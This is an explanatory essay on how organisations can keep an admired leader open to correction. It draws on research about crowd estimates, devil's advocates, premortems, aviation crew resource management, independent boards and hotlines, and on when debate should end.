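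The hidden-profile experiment, by contrast, measured disagreement about the actual decision, and there the differences were large. It would be a mistake to conclude from the meta-analysis that such disagreement hardly matters, and equally a mistake to cite the experiment as evidence that demographic diversity raises profits. (As Wallrich and colleagues point out, the moral and legal case for equal opportunities does not depend on team performance.)

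Meta-analyses of this kind also compare more diverse teams with less diverse ones, not with one able person, so they can't establish whether a company should listen to its founder or to everybody else.

### When to prefer a single expert

For estimates, we can work out when a single expert does better than a group. People in a group usually make two sorts of error. A shared error pushes all their estimates in the same direction, for instance because they have all read the same misleading report. Personal errors push the estimates in different directions, so they partly cancel when the group takes an average. If the shared error typically has size c and each person's own error typically has size b, the average of n people's estimates has an expected squared error of c² + b²/n. An expert whose typical error is e does better if e² is less than c² + b²/n.

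Suppose employees share a typical error of 10, and each also has an independent error that is typically 30. A single employee's estimate is then typically wrong by √(100 + 900), or about 32. The average of ten employees' estimates is typically wrong by about 14, and the average of a hundred by about 10.4. The typical error never falls below 10, however many people join. An expert with a typical error of 12 is therefore more accurate than the average of up to 20 employees, but less accurate than the average of a larger group. A famous leader who knows no more about the question than an ordinary employee is typically less accurate than the average of any two employees.

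An expert is thus most valuable when the group is small or when its members share a misconception. A company must also be able to identify the expert, ideally from a record on similar questions. Without such a record, it may mistake the most confident or most admired person for the expert.

Whether diversity or ability matters more also depends on the kind of problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimates, while ability mattered more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. If nobody in a group can do a proof, averaging their answers won't produce one. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may also be a poor choice for complex problems in which it is hard to show that an answer is right. A member who solves a puzzle can usually convince the others, but one who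 finds the best business strategy may be unable to, and the majority may then outvote them.

One person can also be the better choice when time is short. The student groups that disagreed took 11 minutes longer than those that agreed, a delay that matters little when hiring a good pilot but is too long for a pilot whose engine has just failed.

For most large decisions, however, a company can use both an expert and a group. Suppose the expert's estimate has a typical error of 12, the average of the ten employees' estimates has a typical error of 14, and the two errors are independent. A weighted average that gives the expert 0.57 and the employees 0.43 has a typical error of about 9, lower than either alone. This works only if the employees form their estimates before they hear the expert's, because copied estimates add no new evidence.

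## How can a group keep an admired leader open to correction?

Collecting employees' estimates in writing before the leader speaks is an easy way to correct an admired leader, and probably the one best supported by evidence. No study has compared all the usual practices, so the ranking below is a judgement based on how directly researchers have tested each one.

| Practice, best supported first | Evidence that it improves decisions | Main cost |
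|---|---|---|
| Written estimates before anyone speaks | Good for numerical estimates | A few minutes |
| Including people who really disagree | Fairly good, from small groups | Longer meetings and some friction |
| Directors who can dismiss the leader | Moderate, from company data | Sometimes losing a good leader |
| An assigned devil's advocate | Moderate, but weaker than real dissent | Time, and a risk of empty ritual |
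| Training juniors to challenge and seniors to listen | Good for behaviour, unclear for accidents | Regular training |
| The leader speaking last | Weak and indirect | Almost none |
| Decision rights for specialists, protected reporting | Correlations only | Slower decisions, some false reports |
| The premortem | It lowers confidence, but little is known about results | Part of a meeting |
| Succession plans | Missing | Rivalry among candidates |

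### Writing first and speaking last

The simplest way to collect independent estimates is for everyone to write down a number and a reason, and for someone other than the leader to read them out without names. When the group averages the estimates, individual errors partly cancel. The evidence comes mostly from strangers guessing things like the calories in a meal, and nobody seems to have tested this with a famous founder in the room. The benefit might be larger there, but only if the staff don't already know what the founder thinks. If the founder has already announced a launch date to the press, for example, the engineers' estimates of that date are no longer independent.

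When a group has to choose between options, it would probably help to ask everyone for the facts against their favourite as well as their written preference, because written preferences alone are not enough. In a study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, students wrote down which airline pilot they preferred, and groups that started out agreeing on the wrong pilot nearly always kept to that choice.

A leader who speaks last lets others commit themselves first. The closest test of this is Leana's experiment, but it compared leaders who pushed a solution with leaders who invited ideas, and did not vary who spoke first. The US Coast Guard's *Team Coordination Training Student Guide* (1998) describes a captain who asked, after a briefing on the ship's route, whether anyone had "any better ideas", and nobody offered any. Speaking last is weaker than collecting written views, because the third person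 to speak has heard the first two, and experienced staff can often guess what the boss wants.

### Real and assigned dissent

If everyone agrees with the leader, the group can ask one member to be devil's advocate and argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment, in which each participant read arguments about how much compensation to award in a case. The researchers had written the arguments but presented them as the views of three other people. In some groups one of the three seemed to disagree sincerely, and in others the same person made the same argument because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants who thought the dissenter was playing a part mostly came up with more support for their own first opinion.

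Nemeth, Brown and Rogers followed this up in 2001 by counting and rating people's solutions. A sincere dissenter worked better than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who the others knew actually held the assigned view. So a manager who tells a worried engineer to "play devil's advocate" may weaken the engineer's case. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

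*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers, who resemble the people in a boardroom more than students do. Groups of three tended to look for information that supported the option they already favoured, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate. However, these studies measured thoughts, solutions and information searches, which are only steps towards a good decision.

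An assigned critic still seems better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compares devil's advocates with dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Across 25 groups, those with devil's advocates examined their assumptions better than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan.

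Although a company can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, it can collect written views before a meeting and make sure that someone who disagrees attends, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on the leader.

### The premortem

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise, the premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has just failed. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all the reasons are listed, and the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Because everyone has the same task, someone with doubts can voice them without seeming disloyal. This could reduce both fear and deference.

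Citing a 1989 study, Klein claims that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study did not assess the quality of the reasons. Collins also describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students each used one of five methods to assess a flu lockdown plan. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did.

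Lowering a founder's confidence in a plan is an improvement only if that confidence was too high. If the founder gives the plan an 80% chance of success, dropping to 60% makes the estimate more accurate when the true chance is 50%, but less accurate when it is 80%, and the group might then abandon a good project. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) note that few randomised experiments have tested methods of evaluating plans.

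### Crew resource management

Airlines have gone furthest in training people to contradict a superior. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. According to Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*, the captain had suppressed critical concerns raised by other crew members. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with faulty landing gear. It ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten of the 189 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain for not responding properly to the crew's fuel warnings. Its report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*, adds that the other two flight crew members either did not grasp how little fuel was left or failed to get their concern across.

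NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and in 1981 United started the first comprehensive American course in what became crew resource management (CRM). It teaches captains to invite and use information from their crew, and juniors to speak up. The Coast Guard guide sets out a challenge in five steps, with the example of a ship heading into shallow water:

1. Address the officer in charge directly.
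2. Say that you are very concerned.
3. State the problem: there are five feet of water under the keel, and the bottom is rising.
4. Offer a solution: turn left by 30 degrees, towards deeper water.
5. Ask for a response, for instance whether to call the captain.

If that fails in an emergency, a rule in a Navy training manual, reproduced in Integrated Publishing's *Assertiveness*, tells the copilot to take the controls after the pilot has ignored two demands. Copilots seem to do this rarely. Becker and Ayton found 55 accidents and incidents in which one pilot openly took over from the other, and in 52 of them it was the captain who took over. (Their data leave out flights on which a copilot took over and nothing went wrong.)

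A leader's failure to act is harder to challenge than a wrong action because there is no obvious moment to object. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) reviews 37 major accidents and counts 28 bad tactical decisions that nobody challenged. Twenty of these were failures to act, such as not abandoning an unsafe landing. In such cases, a copilot may keep hoping that the captain is about to correct the error. The same problem arises with a chief executive who won't drop a failing strategy. One remedy is to agree beforehand on a sales figure or date at which continuing requires a fresh decision.

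#### Does the training prevent accidents?

Salas, Burke and colleagues (2001), in *Team training in the skies*, reviewed 58 accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers could not tell whether it made flying safer. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a later review of 28 accounts, found mixed results for learning and behaviour and also could not determine the effect on safety. Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Whither CRM?*, say the question is still open. They found few recent studies and report complaints that the training has often become a box-ticking exercise.

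According to *CRM Effectiveness*, an American aviation safety page, the armed forces reported that after they introduced cockpit resource management training, accidents fell by 28% for Navy helicopters, 51% for Air Force transports and 81% for one type of attack aircraft. But Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990), in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?*, reject claims based on one organisation's accident rate, because accidents are so rare that chance can change the rate a lot. If a service introduced the training after a bad run, regression to the mean would also produce a fall, even if the training had no effect.

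In *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps*, Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008) studied 558 American airline accidents over 20 years. The rate of accidents involving poor crew interaction fell by 68%, from 2.8 to 0.9 per 10 million flights. There were roughly nine such accidents in the first five years and five in the last five, when there were about 70% more flights. The overall accident rate did not fall, mainly because accidents to parked aircraft and during pushback became more common, many of which crew resource management (CRM) training could hardly have prevented. Baker and colleagues think the training probably helped, but cockpit technology improved over the same years, and they had no untrained airlines for comparison.

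Becker and Ayton are more pessimistic. They found that the captain was flying in 71% of 841 accidents and serious incidents from 2000 to 2020, and that this share rose over the period. The two pilots usually take turns to fly, so the share should be about half. When the captain flies, the junior pilot has to catch the captain's errors and may hesitate to point them out. But the captain may instead be overloaded by flying and commanding at the same time.

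To check that captains fly half the time, Becker and Ayton looked at 30 collisions with birds and other wildlife. The captain was flying in 14 of them. With so few cases, the true share of flying done by captains could be between about 29% and 65%. Captains may also take the more difficult landings, which bird strikes would not show. A growing share of accidents with the captain flying doesn't show that the training failed, since accidents may have become rarer with either pilot flying but fallen faster with copilots.

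Better teamwork has probably prevented some crashes, but nobody knows how many. The evidence on behaviour is stronger. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm report in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that observers on ordinary flights saw the desired changes after training that included simulator practice and refresher courses. However, attitudes slipped back within a few years, and a small group of pilots at every airline rejected the training. Some early critics called it "charm school". At one airline in the 1990 paper, between 3% and 15% of participants had worse attitudes afterwards, depending on the measure. A domineering leader may well react the same way.

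The training is also demanding for juniors. Vector's *Assertiveness in the Aviation Workplace* (2015) mentions advice to repeat a concern up to five times, but comments that this works only where employees don't risk their jobs by doing it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that after a 1996 crash in Houston, where the captain had refused the first officer's request to abandon the landing, the NTSB wanted airlines to promise pilots that appropriate questioning would have no bad consequences. A company that sends its staff on an assertiveness course without such a promise puts the risk of speaking up on them.

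### Structural checks

Most of these practices depend on the leader's cooperation. Structural checks still work when the leader stops cooperating.

The strongest safeguard is a board that can dismiss the leader, though founders with voting control can prevent a company from having one. In 2003 the main American stock exchanges began to require that most directors be independent. Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis found that companies that had to change their boards then became more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. Because the rule forced the change, this is better evidence than a simple comparison of good and bad boards. It does not show that these boards made leaders listen more.

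Named decision rights give a specialist the final say on a particular question. A safety engineer might be able to stop a launch, or a finance director to block a payment. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied large American banks and found that those with more powerful risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis took less extreme risks and had fewer bad loans, but cautious banks may simply have chosen to give their risk officers more power. A specialist who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for successes will also tend to say no too often. A company can limit this by letting the board overrule the specialist in writing.

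A protected reporting channel lets employees bypass the leader. Reports should go to someone the leader can't dismiss, such as an independent director. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch reported in 2020 that American companies whose employees used internal hotlines more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Many reports may therefore suggest that staff trust the channel. But companies with trusted channels are probably better run in other ways too.

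Succession plans could make leaders more open to correction by making the threat of dismissal credible, though there seems to be no evidence on whether they do. In the earlier example, secure control was the better choice when p, the chance that the founder's judgement fails, was below 40%. Suppose a well-prepared successor halves the cost of losing the founder, from $4 billion to $2 billion, and nothing else changes. The expected cost in billions of dollars is then 0.1 × 2 + 6p under secure control and 0.3 × 2 + 2p under a board that can dismiss the founder. These are equal when p is 10%, so the threshold falls from 40% to 10%. It falls by more than half because a good successor also reduces the cost of replacing a founder whose judgement has failed.

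### What one follower can do

An employee, voter or small investor usually can't change any of these rules, but can decide how much to believe. This takes four steps:

1. Name the field of the question, and split the question if it belongs to several fields.
2. Look for the leader's record in that field, preferably predictions with dates.
3. Compare specialists, asking which of them have been right before and what each stands to gain.
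4. Count independent judgements and ignore endorsements that merely repeat them.

In September 2026 Musk was asked to advise the American government on the future of warfare. He had written in November 2024 that drones had made crewed fighter jets obsolete. Whether that is true depends partly on building cheap aircraft and software, and partly on air combat, where an enemy jams signals and shoots back. Musk has an outstanding record in manufacturing, and SpaceX knows a great deal about communications, but he has no comparable record in air combat. The claim also depends on when machines can do without a human operator, and his predictions about that have been too early. In 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla did not start carrying paying passengers in them until June 2025.

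Air forces and the makers of fighter jets know more about combat than Musk does, but they have budgets and careers to protect, and drone companies have the opposite interest. A follower should therefore look for analysts who sell neither jets nor drones and whose earlier forecasts are on record. Two analysts who reached Musk's view from different data would add a lot of support for it, whereas a thousand reposts add none. Until a follower finds such support, it is reasonable to take Musk seriously on how cheaply drones can be built and to stay undecided on whether fighter jets are obsolete.

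### When to stop arguing

Critics say that encouraging dissent slows decisions down, and they have some evidence. De Dreu and Weingart combined earlier studies and found that teams that disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. A larger analysis by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn in 2012 found that the average link between such disagreement and performance was close to zero, and that disagreement did less harm when it did not turn into personal conflict. Both analyses report correlations, which may partly reflect failing teams having more to argue about.

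A team should stop debating a decision when further debate would cost more than it is likely to save. If delaying a product costs $1 million a week and an undiscovered flaw would cost $100 million, another week of discussion with a 5% chance of finding such a flaw is worth $5 million, so the team should keep talking. If they find nothing and the chance for the next week falls to 0.5%, that week is worth only $0.5 million and the team should decide. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but even rough guesses help show whether a decision can wait. A choice that is easy to reverse needs little debate, because trying it is often the quickest way to find out who is right.

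Sometimes people still disagree after considering all the available facts. The Navy manual advises crews to agree in advance that, in such cases, they will take the most conservative action until they know more. This works well in a cockpit, where climbing away from the runway is usually safe. In business, it is often unclear which option is conservative, since delaying a product can also ruin a company, so someone needs the authority to decide.

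Once a dissenter has stated an objection and received an answer, they should let the decision go ahead unless they have new evidence. The group should record the objection along with a prediction that later events can confirm or refute, which gives the dissenter a record and the leader a reason to answer carefully. Evidence of danger or fraud is an exception, and the group should keep a channel open for reporting it after the debate ends.

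Such a record also shows when criticism is only a ritual. If real criticism would change one plan in five, the chance of 20 plans in a row going unchanged is about 1% (0.8²⁰). A company whose devil's advocate has changed none of 20 plans should either find a critic who believes the objections or drop the role.
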